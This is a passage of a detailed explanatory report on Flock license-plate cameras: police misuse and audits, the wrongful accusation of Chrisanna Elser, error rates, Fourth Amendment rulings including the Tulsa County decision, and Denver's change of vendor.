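The portal will probably do little to expose stalking, because portals mostly publish totals. Twenty-eight searches for one woman would not stand out in a monthly total of several thousand. Flock also lets departments post their search logs, but when the ACLU of Rhode Island checked that state's portals, it found only two departments that did.

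All of Bluffton's safeguards apply to its own officers, but outside agencies can also search its cameras. DeFlock used a log from a rural county in North Carolina to show how many searches outside agencies can run. Over five months, 4,129 agencies ran 6,389,309 searches that included the county's cameras. Houston police, more than 1,200 miles away, ran 327,222 of them, and the FBI ran 92,716. In a sample of 300,000 searches, 84.4 per cent covered more than 1,000 camera networks, and none covered only one.

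These are not Bluffton's figures, and the town's own would depend on which agencies it shares data with. DeFlock also overstated the problem when it said that a town cannot see outside searches. It could count those searches only because the North Carolina county had a record of every one, and Bluffton could ask for the same kind of record.

The county could not do much with its network audits, though. Its total works out to about 42,000 searches a day, and at ten seconds each, reading them would take nearly 15 people working eight-hour shifts. Flock has also removed officers' names, plates and typed reasons from the audits, so readers could no longer tell if one officer kept searching for the same car. Even if they found something suspicious, they could not order a Houston officer to explain it.

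It would also make little sense for every town to audit these searches, since the same search appears in thousands of towns' records. The searching agency should do the audit because it has the case files and can discipline its officers. A town's residents therefore depend on audits by thousands of departments that the town did not choose. Savannah, Georgia, dismissed six employees in August over their use of Flock. DeFlock The USA reported that in one of those cases, an officer's husband, a federal immigration agent, had used her account for nearly 1,000 plate searches across six states. Bluffton could reduce the risk of such misuse by sharing its cameras only with agencies that publish the results of regular audits. Other agencies might respond by cutting off its officers' access to their cameras.

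### Whether the logs bring misuse to light

Flock's defenders cite the arrests as proof that its safeguards work. Ulevitch told the Post that about 40 officers had faced discipline or charges they otherwise would not have, "thank you to Flock". In an April talk, Flock's chief executive, Langley, mentioned a police chief in northern Georgia who had tracked a former partner, and pointed out that investigators had used Flock's logs to examine the abuse.

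In what appears to be the same case, the police chief in Braselton searched for the plates of his ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. He texted her about it in July 2024, saying he had looked only once. Months later she looked up her plate on Have I Been Flocked and found the other searches. A judge refused her a restraining order for lack of evidence. State investigators arrested the chief in November 2025, and he died before trial.

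The log was useful because it showed that he had lied about the number of searches. But it did not alert anyone while he was making them, although many took place between midnight and 4 a.m. Flock's automatic flagging did not exist yet, and its alerts would have gone to police supervisors in a department he ran. The same problem can arise at lower ranks. In Milwaukee, prosecutors have charged an internal affairs detective, who had been investigating another officer's misuse of Flock, with misusing it too.

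The Institute for Justice says only a few of its cases began with internal investigations and most surfaced because victims complained. Its list supports the first statement better than the second. Most entries do not explain how the case began, and those that do are split fairly evenly among audits, victims and reporters, with about half a dozen each. The firm wants courts to require warrants for these searches, so it has a reason to stress the failures of self-policing. Still, Flock describes a system that catches its own abusers, and audits account for only about a third of the cases whose origin is given.

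The audit cases on the list all date from October 2025 or later, which suggests that departments are getting better at detecting misuse. Automatic flagging has probably helped. Flock said that police in Albany, Georgia, dismissed five officers after automatic flagging picked up signs of misconduct.

Other cases have come to light by chance. The Marshall Project (2026) described an officer who posted a picture of a vehicle on social media. An officer from a neighbouring jurisdiction saw the post and uncovered the unauthorised search.

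Reporters have found misuse that police departments could have found themselves. Police in Sarasota, Florida, learned from a USA Today reporter in August that one of their officers had run roughly 335 suspicious searches, according to Sarasota Magazine (2026). The reporter had used publicly available records. A Washington Post reporter noticed unusual patterns in public data, which led to an officer's arrest in Georgetown, Indiana. In Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, the sheriff's office dismissed a deputy after a reporter's inquiry. The deputy had searched for his former fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years, and she told investigators that she had known about it.

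In these cases, Flock's logs revealed misuse only because someone outside the department read them. Finding misuse this way has become harder since Flock removed names and plates from network audits.

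## A Colorado driver wrongly accused, and how plate readers err

An officer can also harm an innocent driver with a search that breaks no rule. On 27 September 2025, Sergeant Jamie Milliman of Columbine Valley, Colorado, brought a theft summons to Chrisanna Elser's home in Denver. Someone had taken a $25 package from a porch in Bow Mar, a town that Columbine Valley's police also patrol. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that he told her, "this is a lock. One hundred percent. No doubt."

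Flock's plate readers had recorded Elser's green Rivian truck in Bow Mar around the time of the theft, and the sergeant also had doorbell video of the thief, which he refused to show her. When she offered footage from her truck's cameras, he said she could bring it to court. Body-camera recordings that 404 Media obtained for *Cop Used Flock to Wrongfully Accuse a Woman* show that he later yelled at her on the phone when she said she had evidence that cleared her.

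Elser put together her own defence from the truck's GPS records, her phone's location history and video. The truck's footage showed two trips through Bow Mar without a stop, and her tailor's security camera showed her arriving at and leaving a fitting more than a quarter of a mile from the porch. She alleges in her lawsuit that she and her husband contacted officials a dozen times in nine days, and that none of them agreed to look at her evidence (Torpey, 2026, *Colorado Woman Sues Flock After Cameras Used in False Package-Theft Accusation*). She sent everything to the police chief on 11 October. Four days later he complimented her on it ("nicely done btw") and told her that the department had voided the summons.

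### What the cameras showed and what the sergeant inferred

The cameras made no known mistake. They recorded Elser's truck entering Bow Mar at 11:52 and leaving at 12:09, and the thief took the package shortly before noon. Elser agrees that she drove through the town. But the records did not place her truck at the porch and could not show who was driving.

The two recorded times may not even show that she was in town for those 17 minutes. The truck's footage showed two separate trips, so the first time could be from her drive to the tailor and the second from her drive home. The sergeant also told her that she had driven through Bow Mar about 20 times in the past month, which is unremarkable for someone who lives about 50 feet from the town.

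The police chief told The Colorado Sun that after a crime, officers check the cameras to "see who was in the town at the time". This is a reasonable way to find possible suspects and witnesses, but most of the people it identifies will be innocent, and it will miss a thief who came on foot. The doorbell video was better evidence because it showed the thief. Elser says in her lawsuit that the woman in the video does not look like her and ran away without getting into a vehicle.

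The sergeant's refusal to look at Elser's footage was a separate failure. He could have tested his theory within minutes by watching it at her door, but instead she spent 18 days accused of theft. Ten days after he called the case a lock, his department was still asking residents online for video of a dark green Rivian. A letter of reprimand that November called his demeanour unprofessional, but the reported wording includes no criticism of how he reached his conclusion.

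### Kinds of error

In July, the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) counted at least 27 cases since 2018 in which errors involving fixed plate readers affected innocent people. Machine errors accounted for about a third of the cases. In the rest, people had entered wrong information or misunderstood what the system showed. Officers pointed guns in nearly two-thirds of the cases. The share is probably lower among mistaken stops in general, because the list relies on news reports and court records, which are more likely to cover frightening stops.

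The table gives one case of each main kind of error. The Aurora case comes from CBS News, the Minnesota case from the driver's own account, and the Ohio and California cases from the Institute for Justice.

| Error | Documented case | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread character | Toledo, Ohio, 2024: a camera read a 7 as a 2. Police held the driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours | Compare the picture with the hot-list entry |
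| Wrong state | Aurora, Colorado, 2020: police matched a family's Colorado plate to a stolen Montana motorcycle | Compare the state and the type of vehicle |
| Outdated hot list | Hercules, California, 2018: police had not updated the entry for a recovered rental car, and officers held two brothers at gunpoint | Ask the agency that listed the car |
| Incomplete plate | Plymouth, Minnesota, 2026: police surrounded a couple in a borrowed Range Rover | Compare every character on the plate |
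| Correct read, wrong conclusion | Bow Mar, Colorado, 2025: Elser's case | Examine the other evidence |

The Minnesota driver, a motoring journalist, described the stop in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates* (Feder, 2026). Four police cars boxed him and his wife in outside a shop. Officers said the plates were stolen and that they had been tracking him through Flock for days.

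The missing plate, from a carmaker's fleet in California, was 34 03 DTM, according to an account quoted in Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*. Police had entered it in Flock's system as 34 DTM, without the middle digits, which are much smaller than the other characters on these plates. Feder's plate was 34 10 DTM. Flock's cameras reportedly missed the small digits too, but Thomas, the company's communications chief, said the system would have sent an alert even if the digits had been full size. Police want alerts for partial matches because a witness may remember only part of a plate.

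A partial match is a useful lead, but officers need to know that it is partial. Feder wrote that the picture on an officer's phone clearly showed all the characters, so comparing it carefully with the hot list would have revealed two extra digits. An officer told him that police were tracking four other cars with similar plates around Minnesota that week. The same incomplete entry also affected a second journalist, who wrote in Pickup Truck Talk that the system had flagged his Range Rover Sport as stolen.

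Matching a car by its description instead of its plate can also go wrong. In November 2025, police in San Diego were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking, and Flock's vehicle fingerprint led them to a different one, which had been five miles away at the time of the crime, according to the Institute for Justice. Police arrested all three people in the car, and one spent nearly a month in jail.

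### Measured error rates

Published error rates are hard to compare because some count characters or plates and others count alerts or stops. Flock's claim of over 96 per cent accuracy refers to individual characters, according to Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time*. If a camera read each character correctly 96 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would read a seven-character plate correctly about 75 per cent of the time (0.96⁷). The real share is probably higher, because a dirty plate or poor light tends to spoil several characters at once. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town* found that the company's accuracy claims had ranged from 93 to 99 per cent.

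The most detailed recent count of errors comes from Roseville, California, where police checked every alert for a stolen or felony vehicle in 2023 and 2024. They found that 1,011 of the 1,427 alerts, or 71 per cent, were misreads, which is about ten a week. Flock partly blamed the city's "particularly unique deployment", in which the cameras capture only the backs of vehicles. That may explain some of the errors, but the police still have to check every alert, even though most are false.

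Flock says that only nine in every million alerts are flagged as inaccurate, a claim that Security Management's *Clocking Flock* could not verify. Roseville found 1,011 misreads in just 1,427 alerts; at Flock's rate, that many errors would take about 112 million alerts. The most likely explanation is that officers who dismiss a false alert seldom report it to Flock. If so, the company's figure measures how often customers report false alerts rather than how often alerts are wrong.

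In Los Angeles, the main problem was the hot list. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Los Angeles Police Department Automatic License Plate Reader System* covered August and September 2025, when the department's Flock, Motorola and Axon cameras made more than 210.5 million reads. Officers accepted 161 alerts as accurate plate matches, then learned that the cars were not stolen, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*. In many cases, a plate had stayed on the list after the owner got the car back. A test of how well cameras read plates would count all 161 alerts as successes. The 404 Media headline overstates the finding, because the quoted passage does not give the number of alerts that led to a stop. Police recovered 337 stolen cars in the same two months, about two for each of these mistaken alerts.

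In a typical reporting period, police in Oak Park, Illinois, released the driver because of data problems in a third or more of the traffic stops that followed a Flock alert, according to the Institute for Justice. These errors are more serious than Roseville's because officers had already pulled someone over. Oak Park ended its contract in August 2025.

False alerts are an old problem. In 2014, police in Menlo Park, California, reported that their plate readers had recorded 263,430 plates in their first few months. According to the report, as quoted by Privacy SOS, the "vast majority of the hits" were false reads.

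Cities can test the cameras before they buy. When Vallejo, California, was considering plate readers, its police ran a randomised trial with New York University researchers instead of relying on the vendor's word, according to Police1's *Policing Matters Podcast*. Assigning the equipment at random lets researchers separate its effect from other differences between patrols. Independent tests are harder to arrange with Flock, which had turned IPVM away. The company also claimed that IPVM tested plate readers indoors, but later retracted the claim as false.

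### How accurate cameras produce false alerts

Suppose a city's cameras make 100,000 reads in a day, and 10 of them are of wanted cars. The system flags all 10. Of the other 99,990 reads, 1 in 10,000 falsely matches the hot list, which produces about 10 more alerts. Police therefore receive about 20 alerts, half of them wrong, although the system handled 99.99 per cent of the reads correctly.

The share of alerts that are wrong depends on how rare wanted cars are as well as on how accurate the cameras are. If only one wanted car had passed that day, the same cameras would have produced about 10 false alerts and one true one. A much larger share of alerts can therefore be wrong in a quiet town than in a city with many stolen cars, even if the cameras are identical.

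In Roseville, 71 per cent of alerts were false, or about 2.4 for every correct one. By the same arithmetic, if 10 in every 100,000 cars there were wanted, a false match on 1 read in about 4,100 would be enough to produce that result. Some headlines wrongly implied that the cameras misread 71 per cent of all plates.

Most misreads match nothing on a hot list, so they never trigger an alert. Hughes (2026), in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working*, calculated that even 99 per cent accuracy would mean 200 million mistakes a month across Flock's network. Only a tiny fraction could lead to a mistaken stop. Even without an alert, a misread can hide a wanted car, and Jalopnik reported that Roseville's cameras had missed some. It can also store one car's journey under another driver's plate, where an officer might find it weeks later.

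### Checks before a stop

Roseville's written procedure shows how police can keep false alerts from leading to stops. A dispatcher first compares the picture with the hot-list plate, then contacts the agency that listed it to confirm that the plate is still wanted. Officers who find the car must check the physical plate and read it back to the dispatcher. They may stop the car only after the department confirms that the violation is still active.

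Comparing the pictures catches most misreads and wrong states, while contacting the other agency catches outdated entries. Roseville says none of its 1,011 misreads led to a stop or arrest. Although this is the department's own account, it is good evidence that careful checking works even when the cameras perform badly. The claim does not cover correct reads of plates that should no longer have been on the list.

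A stolen car may get away while a dispatcher checks an alert with another agency. But skipping the check is dangerous because police often treat the resulting stops as high-risk. In Los Angeles, officers may call for backup and air support and order the driver out of the car. Department policy requires officers to try to verify an alert first, but 404 Media reported that they often do not.

Brian Hofer, who runs the advocacy group Secure Justice, told CBS News that manual checks are necessary but not enough, because the underlying data may be wrong. In Feder's case, a call to California might only have confirmed the incomplete entry. None of Roseville's checks would have helped Elser, because the cameras had read the plate correctly and the truck was not on a hot list.

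### Who is liable

Drivers who sue over a mistaken stop usually sue the police. Federal civil-rights law allows claims against officers who make unreasonable stops, and against a city if its own policy or custom caused the violation. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a camera had misread a woman's plate, and officers held her at gunpoint without properly checking the plate. A federal appeals court ruled that a jury could find the stop unreasonable. The ruling binds federal courts only in that court's circuit, which covers western states but not Colorado. Officers can also avoid damages if earlier cases had not clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. Many cases settle before trial, and Aurora agreed in 2024 to pay $1.9 million over its mistaken stop.

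It is harder to hold the vendor liable. In October 2026 Elser sued Flock, the two towns, the sergeant and the chief, for herself and other Coloradans whose plates Flock had recorded. Her malicious-prosecution claim is against the towns and the two officers. She accuses Flock of invading her privacy and of negligently designing a system that lets officers search without a warrant, a case number or a supervisor's approval. Torpey reports that she also accuses every defendant of an unreasonable search and argues that Flock acted jointly with the towns.

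Flock replied that its system had correctly located Elser's truck and that interpreting the result was the department's job. In her lawsuit, Elser accepts that the plate scans were right but argues that Flock should have foreseen that officers would misuse accurate records and should have built in more checks.

One of her public statements may complicate the privacy claim. She said after filing that she'd had no idea the cameras existed, but The Colorado Sun had reported a year earlier that she knew from a large sign near her house that Bow Mar used them. She may have meant that she did not know Flock kept a searchable record of her trips, which the sign, as reported, did not mention.

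Requiring a case number, one of the safeguards she wants, would not have helped her, because the sergeant was investigating a real theft and could have entered a genuine number. Review by a supervisor would have been more useful if the supervisor had asked what connected the truck to the porch.

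## The Tulsa County ruling on searching a driver's history without a warrant

Nearly every court that has considered the warrantless searches Elser objects to has allowed them. But on 1 October 2026, Judge Sara Hill of the federal court for the Northern District of Oklahoma ruled that a Tulsa County deputy had violated the Constitution by looking up a month of one driver's movements without a warrant. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) describes the decision as one of the first federal rulings that searching old plate-reader records can be unlawful.

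### The stop

In May 2026 the deputy was parked beside a highway when a plate reader on his car picked up a Mazda SUV from California. He followed it and ran its plate through Flock, typing "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons. Reason quotes Hill's finding that the deputy knew only that the car had a California plate at that point. Both of the reasons he typed would have looked ordinary to an auditor reading the search log.

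Flock returned more than 50 sightings from the past month, in several states. They showed a short trip from Locust Grove, Oklahoma, to the border of California and Arizona and back towards Missouri, according to *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026). The deputy pulled the driver over for following too closely, according to Constantin, or for changing lanes without a signal, according to Smalley. He gave her a warning, then told her that short trips to California usually meant drug trafficking. She refused to let him search the car, so he held her until a police dog arrived. Officers then searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine.

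Hill ruled that the traffic stop was lawful, but that the Flock search and the extended wait were unconstitutional. She excluded all the evidence police gathered after the Flock search began, including the drugs. Police may not prolong a traffic stop to wait for a dog unless they have reason to suspect a crime. If a higher court found on appeal that the trip to California was too weak a reason, it could exclude the drugs without deciding whether Flock searches need a warrant.

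### From a beeper to a phone

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches. Since the 1960s, courts have mostly defined a search as a police intrusion on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Police usually need a warrant for a search, and a judge may issue one only on probable cause. If what they do is not a search, the Amendment does not apply, and they need neither a warrant nor any suspicion.

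An officer may read a licence plate on a public road because anyone can see it there. It is much less clear whether police may collect weeks of sightings, which can reveal a driver's way of life when a single sighting would not. The Supreme Court has never decided this question for plate readers, so lower courts reason from its cases on other kinds of tracking.

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers hid a radio beeper in a drum of chemicals and used its signal to help follow a car to a drug laboratory. The court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements from one place to another, because anyone could have watched him. The defendant had warned that such a ruling would let police watch any citizen around the clock. The justices answered that there would be time to consider "dragnet-type" practices if they ever arose.

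In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a car and followed it for 28 days. The Supreme Court found that this was a search because officers physically attached the device. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* explains the result the same way. A plate reader never touches the car, so that reasoning does not apply to it. But five justices, in separate opinions they wrote or joined, also said that long-term GPS monitoring would invade privacy even without physical contact.

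In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a similar view became law for mobile-phone location records. Police had obtained 127 days of phone-company records showing roughly where a robbery suspect's phone had been. The court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". It stressed that a phone follows its owner into homes and doctors' offices, and that police could use the records to trace anyone's past movements, whether or not that person had been a suspect. It also said its ruling did not call into question conventional tools such as security cameras.

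The most recent case is *Chatrie v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026. After a credit union robbery in Virginia, police had obtained a warrant requiring Google to hand over location data for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. The court held, by six votes to three, that acquiring this data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected the government's argument that a short period of data was too little to count. She wrote that even short-term monitoring can reveal a person's associations, and that the Fourth Amendment's protection does not depend on how much information police obtain. The court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

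| Case | What police used | Record of movements | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Knotts*, 1983 | Radio beeper, with officers following | One journey | No |
| *Jones*, 2012 | GPS tracker on a car | Continuous for 28 days | Yes |
| *Carpenter*, 2018 | Phone-company records | About 101 locations a day for 127 days | Yes |
| *Chatrie*, 2026 | Google's location history | A location every two minutes or so, for up to two hours | Yes |
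| Tulsa County, 2026 | Flock search | Just over 50 sightings in a month | Yes, according to Hill |

### How Hill reached her decision

Hill noted that neither the Supreme Court nor the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court above her, had decided whether looking up plate-reader records is a search. She was therefore free to disagree with the courts that had said it was not, including three federal courts in Oklahoma.

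Courts that allowed these searches had relied on *Knotts*. Hill responded that being visible in public can no longer decide the question, because phones also "move in public places where people can see you in plain view", yet the Supreme Court protects their location records.

She then considered what people expect. A friend might mention seeing someone's car near a shop last week, but nobody expects a stranger to announce "I have been following your car for the last 30 days" and produce a log with photographs, or to share that log with police across the country.

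Hill also gave weight to how the system collects its records. The officers in *Knotts* used their beeper to track a suspect, while Flock's cameras record every vehicle that passes and supply the results "on demand". The deputy could look back over a month in which nobody had suspected the driver of anything. Hill called this "indiscriminate mass surveillance" and wrote that it was "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement practice". She took the second phrase from *Knotts*, treating the case as one that raised the question the justices had put off in 1983.

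Hill accepted that plate readers show a person's movements in less detail than a phone does. In her view, they become a constitutional problem when police can "indiscriminately and passively catalog your whereabouts over an extended period of time" and use the information for any purpose. By that reasoning, an alert that a stolen car has just passed a camera would probably still need no warrant. It is less clear whether an officer could search the past three days without one, because "extended" could mean almost anything between an hour and a month.

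### The argument that snapshots are not tracking

A Flock spokesperson said the ruling "goes against the overwhelming weight of authority" and that the company expected a higher court to overturn it. In November, Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, refused to exclude plate-reader evidence in the case of a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. The man had cited Hill's ruling, but Lewis called its reasoning unpersuasive (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*).

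Lewis wrote that Flock provides "a snapshot of the suspect’s location at a discrete time", and only if the suspect drives past a camera. The Tulsa County figures support him. Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day, compared with about 101 a day in *Carpenter* and an average of 720 a day for the Google data in *Chatrie*. A plate reader also does not record who was driving, and it cannot track the driver into a house or a clinic. The Supreme Court gave phones special protection largely because people still carry them when they leave the road.

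However, the gaps in the record gave the driver in Oklahoma little protection. Fifty snapshots were enough for the deputy to identify a round trip of more than 2,000 miles and form a theory about its purpose. The number of sightings is therefore a poor measure of how much they reveal, since a few in the right places can reveal more than hundreds on one street.

Lewis also criticised Hill for warning that plate readers could become like a fleet of drones over a city. He wrote that judges have to decide cases on present facts and "may not speculate" about Flock's later abilities. That is a sound objection to relying on a hypothetical drone fleet. But in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), a case about thermal imaging of a house, the Supreme Court said that its rule had to take account of more sophisticated systems "already in use or in development". Flock's OS Investigate, which the company is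 testing with police, seems to be such a system.

### Norfolk

Hill's and Lewis's cases both arose from criminal charges. The most developed civil challenge is in Norfolk, Virginia, where the Institute for Justice (2025) sued the city on behalf of residents in 2024 over the city's more than 170 Flock cameras. The court let the case go ahead in early 2025, finding that a reasonable person could believe the system violated society's expectations of privacy. That May, Flock asked to join the case, and Chief Judge Mark Davis refused. According to the Institute for Justice, he said the request came too late and would "throw this case off the rails".

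In its defence, City of Norfolk (2026) argued that the residents lacked standing to challenge searches of their plates, meaning that they had no injury of their own for the court to remedy. It also argued that the police department's use of the cameras was not a search.

In January 2026 the court ruled for the city of Norfolk. *Judge dismisses case alleging use of Flock cameras in Virginia city* (2026) reports that the city had 176 cameras in 75 clusters, which the judge did not consider extensive enough to track people as phone records do. Norfolk has about 53 square miles of land, so there is roughly one cluster for every 0.7 square miles. A driver crossing the city could easily pass several clusters, but could also make many short trips without passing any.

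The residents appealed to the Fourth Circuit, where the case was still pending in October. In 2021, that court held that Baltimore police had conducted a search by using planes to photograph most of the city in daylight, although people appeared only as dots and the planes did not fly at night. The residents can use that ruling to argue that tracking can be a search even when the record has gaps. The city can answer that the planes could follow one dot for hours, which cameras at fixed points cannot do.

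### The Fifth Circuit's two cases

The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had already approved a much smaller network in March. In *United States v. Porter* (Smith, 2026), an officer in Gautier, Mississippi, received an alert that a car linked to a wanted man had passed a camera. The town had no more than ten cameras, and heavy traffic had kept the officer from finding the car after earlier alerts. Judge Jerry Smith took this as a sign that the system fell far short of phone tracking, although he acknowledged that police could use its records to check where a car had been. By July, Porter had taken the ruling to the Supreme Court.

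*Porter* supports the Tulsa County search less than its result suggests. The appeals court decided it before *Chatrie*, and the officer in *Porter* was looking for a car connected with an arrest warrant, rather than reading through the past month of history for a driver he knew nothing about.

On 5 October the same court heard a harder case. *Texas robbery conviction challenged over Flock camera search* (Runnels, 2026) reports that police used Flock to link a man to five armed robberies around Dallas in 2024 by assembling a "pattern of life" from his car's movements. He is serving 60 years. His lawyer told the judges that police started without knowing whom they were looking for and found him within two and a half hours. His lawyers also argued that driving is harder to avoid than carrying a phone, so people do not really choose to expose their movements to the cameras.

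The government replied that Flock's records are "episodic". The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas man seeks to have armed robbery conviction tossed* (2026) reports that Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod pressed the government's lawyer on how many cameras it would take to turn episodes into constant surveillance, asking "when is the tipping point". The lawyer said legislators were better placed to answer. The court had not ruled as of 19 October.

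### Counting the courts

On the day of the Norfolk decision, Flock's chief legal officer said that more than 30 state and federal courts had found that using fixed plate readers is not a search, according to GlobeNewswire's *Federal Court in Norfolk, VA Upholds Constitutionality of License Plate Recognition Technology* (2026). Those rulings favour the company, but they all came before *Chatrie*.

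Later decisions are more evenly divided. At least two federal trial judges have sided with the police since *Chatrie*. A judge in the Central District of California ruled in September that searching Flock's database is not a search under the Fourth Amendment, and Lewis reached the same conclusion two months later. Tokson (2026) argues that recent federal and state cases point towards the cameras being unconstitutional, but his title, *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, overstates the trend in the federal courts.

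Some state decisions predate Hill's ruling. An Oklahoma state court excluded plate-reader evidence in 2024, which led a state legislator to predict that defence lawyers would routinely seek to exclude such evidence, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Gann Highlights Suppression of License Plate Scanner Evidence by State Court* (2024). Defence lawyers can now cite Hill's federal ruling too, as the defendant in Alabama did within weeks.

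### How many cameras, and for how long

An example shows why judges keep returning to the size of the network. Suppose a driver makes four trips a day. The driver would pass a camera less than once a day on average in a town where one trip in five passes a camera, but 20 times a day in a city where every trip passes five.

| | Records kept for 7 days | Records kept for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Few cameras | About 6 sightings | 24 sightings |
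| Many cameras | 140 sightings | 600 sightings |

More cameras record more of a driver's movements each day, while a longer retention period reveals habits. If the driver goes to a clinic every Tuesday, seven days of records would include one visit, which might be a one-off. Thirty days would include at least four, and an officer could reasonably conclude that the driver was having regular treatment.

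Even 600 sightings in a month is only 20 a day, about a fifth of the daily number in *Carpenter*. A court would side with the police if it only compared these figures, but it might not if it considered that 20 sightings a day would probably be enough to show where the driver lives, works and regularly stops.

The seven-day retention period that Flock began recommending in August would therefore strengthen a city's legal position and its drivers' protection. The clause that lets Flock keep Los Angeles police data for five years would weaken both. But deleting records sooner in one city has a limited effect when an officer can search the whole network. If a single city along the route had deleted its records after a week, the Tulsa County deputy could still have found the car's older sightings elsewhere.

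Courts also have to decide which cameras to count. The judges in *Porter* and the Norfolk case looked at the cameras in one town. The deputy used Flock's national database, so the number of cameras in Tulsa County is a poor measure of what he could find. If courts counted every camera an officer can search, a small town could not avoid the warrant requirement by buying only a few.

Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor, doubts that judges can draw a workable line between lookups that count as searches and those that don't. In Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*, he argues that only two rules are coherent. Either looking up plate-reader records is always a search, or it is never a search when the records come from public roads. If the rule depended on the number of cameras, police would stay just under the limit. If it depended on combining sightings from different cameras,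 courts would have to decide when ordinary detective work becomes a search. Kerr expects courts to divide sharply between the two rules.

If the reasoning in *Chatrie* covers plate readers, the amount of data should not matter, and police might need a warrant to look up even a single sighting. Hill's approach avoids that result by focusing on long histories, but it leaves unclear how long a history must be before police need a warrant. A legislature can set a specific number of days, and several have considered doing so.

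### What the ruling leaves unchanged

Hill's decision binds no other court, and other judges in her district can disagree with it. A week after the ruling, the authorities had not said whether they would appeal. A decision by the Tenth Circuit would bind federal courts in Oklahoma and five other states, including Colorado, where Elser's case arose.

Hill's ruling only excluded evidence from one prosecution, so the cameras keep recording. Experts told Smalley that Flock will be much less valuable to police if other judges follow Hill. Police would lose the least in urgent cases, because courts allow searches without a warrant in emergencies, and police looking for a particular car after a shooting can often show probable cause. The Tulsa County deputy could not have shown probable cause from a California plate alone. Searches for an unknown robber are the most doubtful, because police cannot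 tell the judge whose car they want to find, and the Supreme Court has not yet said when a warrant for such a search is valid.

Other defendants may persuade a court that police violated their rights and still be convicted, because judges can admit evidence from an unlawful search if officers reasonably believed it was lawful. The trial judge in *Chatrie* did so, despite finding that the warrant "plainly" violated the Fourth Amendment. Until higher courts settle the question, officers can point to the many decisions that approved plate-reader searches to support that belief.

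Excluding evidence also does nothing for people whom the government never prosecutes. The driver in Oklahoma benefited because officers found drugs. If they had found nothing, she would have waited for the dog and driven away, with no evidence to exclude. Police searched Sklar's plate 63 times without charging him, so he has no evidence to exclude either.

Such a person could sue, but would first have to find out about the search, which is harder now that Flock has removed plates from network audits. The police might then argue, as Norfolk did, that the driver had no standing. Even a driver with standing might receive no money, because judges still disagree about these searches, so officers could argue that the law was not clearly established.

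## Denver's change of vendor and the rules that cities, states and Congress have considered

A city can limit plate-reader searches without waiting for the courts by changing its contract, its vendor or its own laws. Denver has changed its contract and vendor and is still debating whether to change its laws. On 24 February 2026 Mayor Mike Johnston announced that the city would let its Flock contract expire and hire Axon, which already supplied its police with body cameras and Tasers.

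### How Denver fell out with Flock

Denver started a pilot with Flock in early 2024 and eventually had 111 cameras at 70 locations. In May 2025 the council considered adding two years and $666,000 to the contract. Members worried that other police departments could use the records to help federal immigration agents. According to Axios' *Denver's controversial license plate reader extension rejected* (2025), the mayor's office withdrew its support and the council voted 12-0 against the extension. The mayor continued the pilot anyway and promised a surveillance task force, which did not meet until late August.

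Search logs showed that officers had run more than 1,400 immigration-related searches of Denver's data between June 2024 and April 2025, according to a Colorado Newsline finding cited in the Journal's *DeFlock Durango proposes ordinance regulating use of automated license plate readers*. Many of those officers may have been searching nationwide rather than targeting Denver. But Denverite's *Denver council delays vote on Axon license-plate surveillance amid public debate* (2026) reported that city officials did not know for months that agencies around the country could search the data. Flock has insisted that it does not work with immigration authorities and that its customers control their data.

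In October 2025 Johnston extended the contract for five months without a council vote, adding measures meant to keep federal authorities out. CBS News reported that nine of the 13 council members accused him of deliberately evading their oversight and asked the city auditor, Tim O'Brien, not to countersign the extension.

O'Brien refused to sign the Flock contract in February. According to CBS News' *Denver auditor refuses to sign city's current contract with Flock Group*, he had learned that 80 per cent of those with access to Denver's data were outside the city's Department of Public Safety. They included the state patrol and town police departments across Colorado, so keeping federal agents out had not given Denver control over who used its records. The mayor's office replied that the contract had taken effect when Johnston signed it, and that the auditor's job was to check approvals,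 paperwork and funding. Johnston announced the switch to Axon a few days later.

### The vote on Axon

On 31 March, the day the Flock contract ended, the council voted seven to six to approve the one-year, $150,000 Axon contract for 50 cameras. According to Axios' *Denver City Council considers Flock's replacement* (2026), contracts under $500,000 do not need a council vote, but the mayor had told members he would bring them a long-term agreement. The Axon contract and the Flock extension that the council rejected both cost $3,000 per camera per year, but only the Flock extension was above the threshold. A mayor could therefore avoid a vote by buying fewer cameras or agreeing to a shorter term.

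Much of the dispute was about whether the city should write its rules before buying the cameras. Council members received the contract on 13 March, and the Denver Surveillance Task Force on 19 March. In a letter urging a "no" vote, task force members and community organizations complained that they had not had time to finish proposing regulations. They also quoted Axon's own ethics board, which had recommended in 2019 that police should not acquire plate readers without "an open, transparent, democratic process". Nine of the board's 12 members resigned in 2022, after Axon announced plans for a drone armed with a Taser.

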